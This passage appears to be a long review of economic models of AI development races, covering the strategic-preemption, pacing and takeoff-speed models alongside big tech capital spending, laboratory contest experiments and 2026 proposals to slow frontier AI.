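The payoffs in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* show why a worse shared disaster doesn't make either of two players more cautious about deploying AGI. Let V be the value of the AGI, I the cost of deploying it, s the chance that it is safe, and D what each player loses in a disaster. If the winner takes everything, the players expect

first to deploy: sV − (1 − s)D − I

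second: −(1 − s)D.

Being first is better whenever sV is more than I, however large D is.

With V = 25, I = 10, D = 100 and s = 0.8, the first player's expected payoff is −10 and the second's is −20, so both would rather be first. Deploying has a positive expected value only if V is above 37.5, but being first is better than being second once V is above 12.5. Between those values, which the paper calls the suicide region, players rush to deploy at an expected loss. If a disaster were ten times as bad, the upper threshold would rise to 262.5 and the lower would stay at 12.5, widening the region.

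Waiting would make deployment safer, since s rises with research time in the model, but a player who waits risks letting the other deploy first. Suppose V stays at 25 while s rises from zero. Being first becomes better than being second when s reaches 10/25, or 40%. After that, each player wants to deploy just before the other, so deployment happens as soon as s reaches 40%, when both expect −60. If both could wait until s was 96%, the first to deploy would expect 10 and the second −4.

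The disaster loss matters again when players trust themselves more than their rivals, because a larger loss then gives them more reason to hurry. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. Deploying first then also seems to lower the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth 10 if the disaster loss D is 100. That covers the whole cost of deploying, so the player would want to be first even if the prize were worthless.

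The second player's payoff assumes that the other player deploys. If neither deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −10. As in a stag hunt, each player therefore rushes only if it expects the other to. The paper assumes that each player does expect this, because it treats a rival's acceleration as the default once a race has started. It contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first.

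Two policies would eliminate the suicide region in the model. One gives the second player part of the prize. In the example, a share of 40% raises both thresholds to 62.5, so nobody deploys at a loss. The other makes the first player pay a penalty of 2D after a disaster, so that it takes both players' losses into account. The paper acknowledges that nobody could collect the penalty after an existential disaster, so it would work only by deterring players beforehand.

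### When rivals can see each other slow down

A firm that holds back influences its rival more if the rival can see this and respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms develops at full speed until it decides to stop for good. Once one has stopped, the other carries on until the risk of disaster outweighs the proportional gain in profit from going further.

In one example, the prize grows by 30% per unit of time as a firm's technology improves, and a lead gives the firm a larger share of it. The disaster rate starts at 20% and grows exponentially at 40%. If a lead made no difference, firms would stop after 1.0 units of time. With the main setting for the value of a lead, rivalry keeps them going longer, and the more advanced firm stops somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5. The upper figure is the time at which two equally advanced firms would each want to stop if the other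 stopped too. At that point, each firm knows that its rival will see it stop and will then prefer to stop as well.

The argument fails when firms know too little about each other. If news that a rival has stopped takes too long to arrive, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain. The same happens in every equilibrium if each firm thinks it quite likely that its rival is the kind that never stops. Faster news doesn't always help, because when trust is moderate it can give each firm a reason to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

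In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of it. Firms can race at full speed or *pace* themselves by keeping level with safety research. Development costs nothing in this model, so firms go too fast rather than spend too much.

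Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profit by 20% a year, while its rival's progress lowers it by 10%. Safety research moves at half of full speed, and firms discount future profits by 30% a year. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace. Racing together adds 5 percentage points of growth, so both firms are better off pacing if the yearly disaster rate is above 5%. A firm that slows down alone gives up 10 points, half of its own 20%, so if its rival will race regardless, it should slow down only if the disaster rate is above 10%.

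The table gives the value of each path as a multiple of current yearly profit when both firms start level with safety research. The last column shows how long firms could keep new models hidden before pacing stopped being an equilibrium.

| Yearly disaster rate | Both race | Both pace | Equilibria if progress is visible | Longest lag that allows pacing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 4.17 | 4.00 | Racing | None |
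| 6% | 3.85 | 4.00 | Racing and pacing | 0.9 years |
| 9% | 3.45 | 4.00 | Racing and pacing | 6.1 years |
| 12% | 3.13 | 4.00 | Pacing | Any |

(The fourth column covers strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions and the state of safety research.)

In the middle two rows, firms can keep to a slow pace by threatening to race forever if either one speeds up. A lag weakens the threat because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. With a lag of any length, both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every disaster rate, which means that long lags can allow restraint but never guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag by tracking models before release.

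The size of the lead affects whether firms slow down. If one firm is slightly ahead when it reaches the safety line, it can slow down and let the other catch up, after which both pace their growth. If the leader is already far beyond the safety line, it would lose too much growth and risk disaster while it waited for safety research, so it keeps racing.

The risk of a shared disaster restrains firms here but not in the suicide region, because here a firm that slows down can change what its rival does next. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster. If firms also cared about harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain. They also assume that firms know the disaster rate. Nobody knows it for AI, and the table shows that a difference of a few percentage points can decide whether pacing is possible.

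### How much slower a common rule would be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates in months how much a race speeds up development. The model covers the "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose a fixed share of their compute for capability research. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all of them have.

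A developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. In the baseline, each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 1.08, and a year multiplies them by 2.5. When development is slower, developers learn more about safety before they reach each level of capability, but they also spend more time at dangerous levels.

Gan asks how much a month of delay has to reduce the accumulated risk before a developer accepts the delay. Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for everyone, the required reduction is 0.25% a month, the same as the discount rate. The developers arrive together, so delay doesn't affect anyone's chance of the prize.

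A racing developer needs far more than that. With n developers, each counts only 1/n of the risk that its own speed adds, so the reduction has to be n times as large to make up for the same gain. If δ is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start counts, and w is the prize's share of everything at stake, the required reduction is

nδ + κ(n − 1)w.

With n = 3, δ = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and w = 0.5, this is 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month, which is 33 times the figure under a common rule.

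| Case | Compute for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

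#### The contest and the shared risk

Developers race too fast partly because they want the prize and partly because each counts only a third of the risk it adds. If speed no longer affected the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common rule achieves. But if each developer first counted all the risk it adds, the chance would fall to 33%. Removing the effect of speed on the prize after that would account for only 39% of the total reduction.

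The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores most of the risk it adds also gives more weight to the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap. When Gan refits the model so that a full-speed race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest explains 69% if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second. The average is 44%, which makes the shared risk the larger part.

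#### Publication, restraint and audits

If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work at the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each developer's research would then change the risk for everyone in proportion to its effect on everyone's arrival. In Gan's model, developers would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real open releases are delayed and incomplete, so part of the contest would remain. These releases would also reach foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

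If one of the three developers cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the common rule achieves. A voluntary promise by all three to follow the common rule wouldn't hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. It can still reduce risk if audits lead developers to do more safety work. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Developers would lose part of the benefit by also raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would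 be 4.1%.

#### What the numbers rest on

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chooses κ so that racing developers put half their compute into research, and finds that discounting and shared risk alone can't explain such a fast race. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends on the same inputs. It is also the best pace for the developers jointly, not for society, because the calculation leaves out customers and everyone else whom a catastrophe would harm.

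Delay helps in the model mainly because safety knowledge grows with time. Gan sets the learning rate so that a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, a target he also takes from the AI Futures Project's judgments. If developers learned nothing about safety while they waited, even a common rule wouldn't slow them down. At three quarters of the assumed learning rate, racing developers would put 95% of their compute into research and face an 89% chance of catastrophe. At twice the assumed rate, the chance would be 44%.

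The calibration fails if a full-speed takeoff takes less than about 13 months or carries less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, because no value of κ then makes racing developers choose a 50% research share. A longer takeoff changes the results less. If the race takes 36 months, the common rule stretches it to 84 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4%. Gan describes his numbers as illustrative, and the direction of the results deserves more confidence than the number of months.

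### What the total still determines

These models differ in why developers go too far, and therefore in whether greater danger would slow the race. They also differ in what an outsider would need to know besides total spending.

| Model | Why developers go too far | Effect of greater danger | What matters besides the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deng and colleagues | Winning a stage takes chances from the rival | Not in the model | Who leads, and whether leads last |
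| *The AI investment race* | Early investment takes positions from rivals | Not in the model | Who borrowed, and who owns part of whom |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Each expects the other to deploy | None, or more haste | How safe each thinks its rival is |
| Fudenberg and Koh, both papers | Each doubts that the other will slow down | More restraint | The leader's position, and how quickly rivals see it |
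| Gan | Speed wins the prize, and each counts a third of its added risk | Slower development | How each developer divides its compute |

The formula for total spending in a lottery contest still works within a single stage. In the race to win two stages, it gave 18.75 for the stage in which A was ahead. But the prizes in that stage come from the values of being ahead or behind, which depend on how costs are distributed.

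Suppose A's unit cost is 0.8 and B's is 1.2. In a single contest their total effective spending is 50, the same as for two developers with unit costs of 1. In the race to win two stages, it averages 54.5, compared with 64.1 for the equal-cost developers. If the race reaches a final stage, the total there is still 50. But if A wins the first stage, the total in the second is only 11.4, because B's expected payoff would be small even if it drew level. If B wins the first stage, the total in the second is 27.4. A's chance of winning the prize is 74%, up from 60% in the single contest. Using the average cost would overestimate total effective spending in the two-win race by about 17%, although it gives the exact total for a single contest.

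Developers in Gan's model choose their research shares once and never respond to each other's progress. Even so, a single total can't capture how rivals affect a developer's payoff, because they affect it through both the sum that determines the odds of the prize and the combined risk from all of them. Two groups of rivals can match on one of these and differ on the other.

When the developers publish all findings immediately, a single total is again enough. The date of arrival and the chance of catastrophe depend only on the developers' average contribution, so both are the same whether one developer does most of the research or all three share it equally.

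## Checking race models against observed spending

The lottery contest model predicts total spending when the value of the prize is known. Real AI companies' accounts show what they spend, but outsiders don't know how much the companies think winning is worth. Solving the model's formula for the prize gives an estimate of that value from their spending. However, this requires a figure for spending on the race, which company accounts don't list separately.

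### What the largest companies spend

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collects the capital spending of the biggest American data-centre builders from company filings. The last column below gives the companies' guidance for 2026 after their third-quarter results, as Fitzgerald reports it. Figures are in billions of dollars.

| Company | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 guidance |
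| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 31 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Total | 150 | 360 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's figures for 2022 and 2025 cover financial years that end in June, so the table overstates the growth in its spending. For the third quarter alone, Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that the four companies spent $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald's total is just over $210 billion, mainly because he includes Amazon's finance leases.

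Most of this money goes to AI, but the guidance doesn't separate AI from warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud unit accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion, or about 65%. If everything other than AI still costs the $150 billion that the four spent in 2022, a rough estimate of AI's share is $575 billion of a $725 billion total, or 79%. The true share is lower if warehouse and ordinary cloud spending has grown since 2022, and higher if some of the 2022 money already went to AI.

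The share for training the most advanced models is much harder to find. The best evidence comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of that, and that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion, or 66%. At a yearly rate, the $5.93 billion is about $12 billion, less than 2% of what the four large companies are spending on capital projects.

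The comparison makes training look smaller than it is. Anthropic pays for capacity as it uses it, while capital spending buys equipment that lasts for years. Anthropic's five largest compute contracts would cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity. Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic, sell it compute and compete with it (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). Some of Amazon's capital spending is therefore effectively Anthropic's race spending, which makes it unclear who the players are.

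### Working back to the prize

If the four companies are equal, all their spending counts towards the race and the lottery rule applies, their total spending is three quarters of the prize. If they spend $725 billion in total, which is within the range of guidance, the prize is 725/0.75, or about $967 billion for each year's race. Each company spends $181 billion, has a one-in-four chance of winning and expects a net gain of $60 billion.

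The implied prize of $967 billion can be checked against cloud sales. Amazon's cloud unit sold $46 billion in the third quarter and Google's sold $30.7 billion. Microsoft's Azure sold $33.2 billion, according to *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026). At that rate, the three would sell about $440 billion a year, including a lot of business unrelated to AI. The implied prize is more than twice that, and it should be compared with profit before equipment costs, which is smaller than sales.

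The $967 billion prize looks less extreme if one year's purchases serve several years of competition. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years. If $725 billion of equipment gives the companies their shares of six yearly prizes, those prizes total $967 billion, or $161 billion a year before discounting. (This leaves out later purchases, which would dilute the older equipment's share.) The same spending could therefore reflect very different beliefs about how profitable AI will be.

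The number of firms and the returns parameter matter too. With n equal firms, the prize is total outlay times n/(r(n − 1)). In billions of dollars, a total of 725 implies:

| Equal firms | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2,900 | 1,450 | 1,160 |
| 3 | 2,175 | 1,088 | 870 |
| 4 | 1,933 | 967 | 773 |
| 5 | 1,813 | 906 | 725 |

Adding SpaceX as a fifth racer changes less than the table suggests, because its spending also raises the total. SpaceX plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Under the lottery rule, five equal firms spending $813 billion in total imply a prize of $1,016 billion.

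Uncertainty about how much of the spending belongs to the race matters more. If 79% of the $725 billion counts, the prize for four firms falls to $767 billion. If half of the spending serves customers the companies already have, the prize is $483 billion, and if only a tenth is race spending, it is $97 billion. The division is partly artificial, since companies can use the same chips to train a model at night and answer customers' questions during the day.

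Spending by company doesn't settle the matter either, because different assumptions about prizes and compute costs fit the same budgets. The midpoints of the companies' guidance are $220 billion for Amazon, $200 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $140 billion for Meta, a total of $730 billion. If the companies pay the same for compute and differ only in their prizes, each prize is X²/(X − x), where X is total spending and x is the company's own. This gives prizes of $1,045 billion for Amazon, $1,005 billion for Alphabet, $952 billion for Microsoft and $903 billion for Meta. But the budgets also fit a common prize of $993 billion, with Meta paying 24% more than Amazon for each unit of compute. Amazon's chance of winning is 30% if the prizes differ and 33% if the compute costs differ.

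One total therefore cannot identify the prize, because it gives a single equation with four unknowns (the prize, n, r and the share of spending that belongs to the race). Two firms with r = 0.5 imply a prize of $2,900 billion if all the spending counts, and five firms with r = 1.25 imply $363 billion if half of it does. Since every total fits some prize, the exercise can't show that the model is wrong. A second year of data helps only if the other unknowns stay constant. Roughly doubled spending could mean that the prize has doubled, or that r has risen from 0.5 to 1 with the prize unchanged.

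### Inferring a boom instead of a prize

Wachter and Wachter interpret the same spending without assuming a race between developers. They argue that companies wouldn't invest this much unless they expected AI to become far more productive, and they calculate how much more productive it would have to be for the last dollar invested to break even.

In the model, the AI sector invests until the expected return on one more unit of capital equals its cost, which is the return investors require plus depreciation. A *boom* multiplies the sector's productivity, and the amount of capital worth having rises in the same proportion. The required return cancels out of the ratio of new to old capital stock, so one can calculate the size of the boom from that ratio without knowing that return.

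A simplified version shows how to infer the size of the boom from spending. Suppose a quarter of the equipment wears out each year. The five companies that Wachter and Wachter study (the four above and Oracle) invested $155 billion in 2022, enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the companies will invest $1,090 billion in 2027. After a year of wear and that investment, the stock would be 620 − 155 + 1,090 = $1,555 billion, or 2.5 times the old one. Their full calibration gives a productivity boom of about 2.7.

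The result depends on how much of the 2022 spending was for AI. If only $80 billion was, the same calculation gives a stock 4.2 times as large. Wachter and Wachter make the same point about their own baseline, which includes warehouses and offices.

Companies may also be investing in case a further boom arrives. Suppose capital's share of income is one third and productivity has a 50% chance of rising by another factor of 2.7 next year. With no costs of adjusting quickly, under the model's formula it is worthwhile to hold 78% more capital today than if no further boom were possible. Wachter and Wachter assume a two-year window with a 50% chance of such a boom each year. Depending on how many booms arrive, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030 and makes up between 8% and 39% of the economy.

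Forecasting growth from investment assumes that companies are right on average and that their returns are new. In a contest, part of a company's return on extra spending comes from reducing its rivals' chances of winning, so spending can be high without the technology being worth that much to the industry. If investment is 1.5 times the efficient level, as in the Bank for International Settlements working paper, the simplified calculation gives a stock 1.9 times the old one instead of 2.5 times. Rivalry therefore makes forecasts based on investment overstate growth, and ordinary demand makes the contest calculation overstate the prize.

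### Rivalry or expected demand

The companies attribute their spending to both customer demand and competition with rivals. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (quoted in Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Anthropic's prospectus also describes more customer demand than its compute can serve. But Anthropic also claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Companies selling shares have reasons to stress both demand and urgency, so statements like these can't settle what drives the spending.

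The explanations overlap because higher future demand makes the prize in a race more valuable. Their predictions differ when an event affects one company but gives the others no new information about demand. The table starts from four equal firms that spend a total of $725 billion competing for a prize of $967 billion.

| Event | Lottery contest | Each firm invests for its own customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
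| One firm commits $20 billion more for private reasons | Each rival cuts by about $4 billion | No response |
| One firm leaves and its customers move to the others | Each remaining firm raises spending to $215 billion, and the total falls to $644 billion | The others expand to serve them, and the total stays near $725 billion |
| Everyone expects AI to earn more | All spend more | All spend more |
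| Rivalry intensifies, with no change in demand | Only firms in the race spend more | Not in the model |

The first row may be surprising, because people who speak of an arms race usually mean that one side spends more when the other does. In the lottery contest, a company responds that way only if its rivals' combined spending is below a quarter of the prize, and here it is more than half the prize. If companies are raising their budgets in response to one another, either they are learning about demand from each other's announcements or the lottery contest is the wrong model. In a model of a race with several stages, for example, both sides spend more when the laggard catches up.

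In July, all four companies forecast higher spending than they had in January. That fits either explanation, because they all saw the same growth in demand. A better test would use a change in spending whose cause affected only one company. Microsoft's cut of $5 billion in October came from suppliers' delays, so it was weak evidence about demand. The lottery contest predicts that each rival would respond by spending about $1 billion more. Amazon kept its guidance when it reported a day later, but it had little time to react, and an estimate of "approximately $220 billion" is too rough to show a change of that size. A researcher would need many such events and the dates on which rivals learned of them.

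Price changes offer another test of the models. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) reports that Meta attributed an earlier increase in its spending forecast to rising component prices. In a lottery contest, a price rise that affects all firms equally leaves their spending unchanged, so they buy less. Meta seems instead to have decided roughly how much equipment it wanted and paid the higher price, at least in the short run.

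Investment by a company outside the race should show the effect of demand alone, because rivalry gives it no reason to spend. Oracle, which rents out data centres, plans to spend $90–95 billion in its 2027 financial year, up from about $55.7 billion. But its customers include OpenAI and Meta, whose orders may come from the race, so its spending may not reflect demand alone. Wachter and Wachter list smaller companies that rent compute to the large ones, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, and the same problem applies to them.

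Companies that use AI but don't develop it are a cleaner comparison. A survey of 180 senior technology executives at large American companies found that none planned to cut its AI budget and 73% expected to raise it, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). This is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that demand is large enough to pay for $725 billion a year of spending.

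Investors are less sure. In a Bank of America survey cited in the same article, only 16% of fund managers wanted companies to increase capital spending, and 52% expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a cut within six months. Either these investors expect less demand than the companies' managers do, or they think those managers are spending more than is good for shareholders. Laboratory experiments give reason to take the second possibility seriously.

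### How people spend in laboratory contests

In a typical experiment, subjects receive tokens that they can later exchange for money. They buy lottery tickets for a prize, keep what they don't spend, and repeat the game for many rounds. The experimenter sets the prize, the cost of tickets and the number of players, and so knows the Nash equilibrium spending exactly, which is never possible for real companies.

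Roman Sheremeta's 2013 survey, *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, compares 30 contest experiments. In the median experiment, subjects spent 72% more than the equilibrium amount. Spending also varied widely between individuals, even when they had the same prize, costs and information.

Sheremeta reviews several explanations:

- People make mistakes, and the payoffs punish small ones only lightly.
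- They enjoy winning itself. When Sheremeta offered a prize worth nothing in a 2010 experiment, more than 40% of subjects still paid to compete for it.
- They care about doing better than others, and a ticket that lowers a rival's chances is then worth more to them.
- They treat a small chance of winning as larger than it is.

The first explanation also applies to the AI example. If one of the four firms overspends by 20%, or $36 billion, its expected payoff falls by only $1.7 billion, from $60.4 billion to $58.7 billion. A board would struggle to notice the error. If all four overspend by that much, each one's expected payoff falls to $24.2 billion.

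Overspending also lowers the estimate of the prize. If AI companies exceeded the equilibrium by 72%, four of them would together spend 1.29 times the prize, and spending of $725 billion would imply a prize of $562 billion instead of $967 billion. They would then expect to lose money on the race, which cannot happen in equilibrium, but groups of laboratory subjects regularly spend more than the prize.

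Several findings suggest that the median figure is too high for AI. In a 2014 experiment, Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy compared a lottery for the whole prize with a rule that divided the prize in proportion to spending, keeping equilibrium spending the same. Under the sharing rule, subjects spent closer to the equilibrium amount and differed less from one another, and rising marginal costs reduced the errors further. This suggests that AI companies would overspend less if several of them end up dividing the market. Lim, Matros and Turocy (2014) found that subjects' choices were further from rational best replies in larger groups, so the errors may be smaller in a race among a few companies.

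Budgets also seem to matter. Subjects given more tokens tend to bid more, although the equilibrium bid is the same for any endowment large enough to cover it. The large technology companies and Oracle together spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $542.9 billion their operations generated, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). If they behave like the subjects, their spending should slow as money gets tighter, even if the prize stays the same. A slowdown would therefore be weak evidence that the companies had lost faith in AI.

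The subjects in these experiments are mostly students playing for small sums. A company has analysts and shareholders to restrain it, though it may also have a chief executive who badly wants to win. The experiments show that people depart from equilibrium in a consistent direction, but how far companies depart from it is unknown.

### Testing neutrality with real contributors

Experiments on shared goods test distribution independence more directly. James Andreoni's 1993 study, *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, used groups of three. In one treatment, each subject had 7 tokens to divide between private use and a shared good. In the other, each had 5 tokens to divide, and the experimenter automatically put 2 more into the shared good for each subject. If distribution independence holds, subjects should give 2 fewer tokens in the second treatment, leaving the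 total unchanged.

Subjects voluntarily gave an average of 2.78 tokens without the 2-token tax and 1.35 with it. Voluntary giving fell by 1.43 tokens, or 71.5% of the tax, so total contributions, including the tax, rose. Andreoni interpreted the fact that giving fell by less than the tax as evidence of warm glow, the satisfaction people get from giving itself.

Instead of taxing everyone equally, some experiments change how income is distributed within a group. Chan, Mestelman, Moir and Muller did this in 1996 with groups of three. Group totals moved broadly as the theory of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian predicts, but poorer subjects gave more than predicted and richer ones gave less. A 2013 experiment by Maurice, Rouaix and Willinger found that redistributing income had no significant effect on the total.

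In these experiments the theory predicted the total better than individual choices, because errors in one direction partly offset errors in the other. That is encouraging for an analyst who wants only the total, but the same offsetting can't be expected in spending races, where the common error is for everyone to spend too much. The results for taxed subjects are also a reason not to assume that public money for AI safety research would fully displace company money.

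### What leaderboards show about the race

The quality of the AI models that developers produce is evidence about a race, as are their budgets. Leaderboards rank these models, often by asking people which of two answers they prefer. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) treats competition on leaderboards as a game in which developers divide investment among abilities such as coding and mathematics. Each developer maximises its average chance of beating a rival, weighted by category, minus its costs.

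This game isn't aggregative, because a developer's results depend on how strength is divided among its rivals as well as on their total strength. Under one common scoring rule, a developer's chance against a single rival is its own strength divided by the pair's combined strength. Suppose a developer has a strength of 10. Against rivals of 10 and 10, it wins half its comparisons. Against rivals of 15 and 5, which have the same total, it wins 40% and 67%, an average of 53%. In a lottery contest, its chance of winning would be one third in both cases.

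In this game, developers that turn money into ability in similar ways end up with similar AI models, while lasting advantages in particular fields can keep the models distinct. Spending patterns can mislead an observer about how similar the models are. In one of the paper's examples, two developers each put all their money into a different activity, yet their models have almost the same profile of strengths because the money spills over into the other ability differently for each developer.

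Raman and colleagues then examine data from LM Arena, a site that ranks models by such votes, and OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. Developers improved most in the categories where they lagged, but kept some of their strengths. Over time, more developers came close to the front, and users spread their requests over more developers. Some catching up would happen by chance, since a model that scored badly in one category through bad luck will tend to score better next time, but luck alone doesn't explain why more developers are now near the front.

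The presence of many developers near the frontier fits poorly with race models in which one early lead makes everybody else give up, and so does Google's spending. Love and Soper write that the company has struggled this year to keep up with Anthropic and OpenAI, yet its capital spending more than doubled. However, Google also builds data centres for cloud customers, so it would have a reason to keep building them even if it gave up on having the best model.

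## Working out the effect of entry, restraint, mergers and compute prices

Many policy questions need only a percentage change, which in this model doesn't depend on the size of the prize. In a lottery contest among n equal developers, total effective spending is (V/c) × (n − 1)/n, where V is the prize and c is the unit cost. Adding a fourth developer to a race of three raises the total by 12.5%, whether the prize is $100 billion or $1,000 billion. The table starts from three equal developers, a prize of 100 and a unit cost of 1.

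| Change | Total effective spending | Each of the other developers spends | Total outlay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.7 | 22.2 | 66.7 |
| A fourth equal developer enters | 75.0 | 18.8 | 75.0 |
| One developer cuts its spending to 10 | 58.5 | 24.3 | 58.5 |
| Two developers merge, or one leaves | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Compute costs everyone 10% more | 60.6 | 20.2 (all three) | 66.7 |
| Compute costs one developer 10% more | 64.5 | 22.9 | 66.4 |

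### What people proposed in 2026

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wanted the tools in case slowing down became necessary, and did not ask for an immediate pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

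Dario Amodei signed the letter and went further in September, proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

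On 29 September, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but nobody can enforce the Accord in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Microsoft and Amazon account for more than half of the capital spending that the four largest builders planned for 2026.

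### A fourth developer enters

When a fourth equal developer joins, the other three spend less, which offsets a little over half of the newcomer's spending. Their expected payoffs each fall from 11.1 to 6.3.

Entry also raises the total when the developers are unequal. Before entry, the incumbents' shares add up to 1. After entry, the entrant spends something and so has a positive share s, which leaves the incumbents' shares adding up to 1 − s. No developer's share rises when the total rises, so the incumbents' shares can add up to less than before only if the total is higher.

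This proof also covers Loury's race with discounting, where the share of raffle tickets that nobody owns shrinks as total spending grows, and the race in which the chance of disaster rises with total spending. In the second race, an entrant's caution can make the increase in total spending smaller but can't turn it into a decrease. In the earlier example, three developers that would each lose 100 in a disaster spent 48.7 in total and faced a 9.3% chance of one. An entrant that would lose 300 spends only 5.7, but the total still rises to 51.4 and the chance of disaster to 9.8%. An entrant that would lose more than about 475 stays out.

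The proof applies to the total used in the share functions. Under Tullock's rule with r below 1, this is the sum of everyone's xʳ, and total effective spending can move in the opposite direction. If r is 0.5 and the fourth developer pays five times as much for compute as the others, it still enters and wins 8% of the time. The sum rises, but total effective spending falls from 33.3 to 32.6 because the incumbents' effective spending drops by more than the entrant adds. With r above 1, developers' shares can jump, and entry may reduce the total in the share functions, as C's entry did earlier.

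#### Reasons to enter anyway

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can make the whole industry safer than it would be without that company, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He concedes that a company at the front also speeds up the field. His argument therefore depends on a benefit that the share-function models leave out.

One such benefit is a safer winner. Suppose only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and the risk depends on who wins, not on total spending. The chance of disaster is 10% if an incumbent wins and 2% if the entrant does. If developers ignore this risk when they choose their spending, entry lowers the overall chance of disaster from 10% to 8%, because the entrant wins a quarter of the time. The benefit disappears if the more crowded race makes the incumbents careless enough to raise their own risk above 12.7%.

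A careful company might also influence its rivals. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in those practices. To include this, the model would need an entrant that makes everyone's spending less dangerous. Adding a fourth developer with a disaster loss of 100 raises total spending from 48.7 to 54.9 and the chance of disaster from 9.3% to 10.4%. To bring the chance back to 9.3%, the entrant has to make each unit of spending about 15% less dangerous. An 11% reduction would be enough if developers kept their spending the same, but they spend more when spending is safer.

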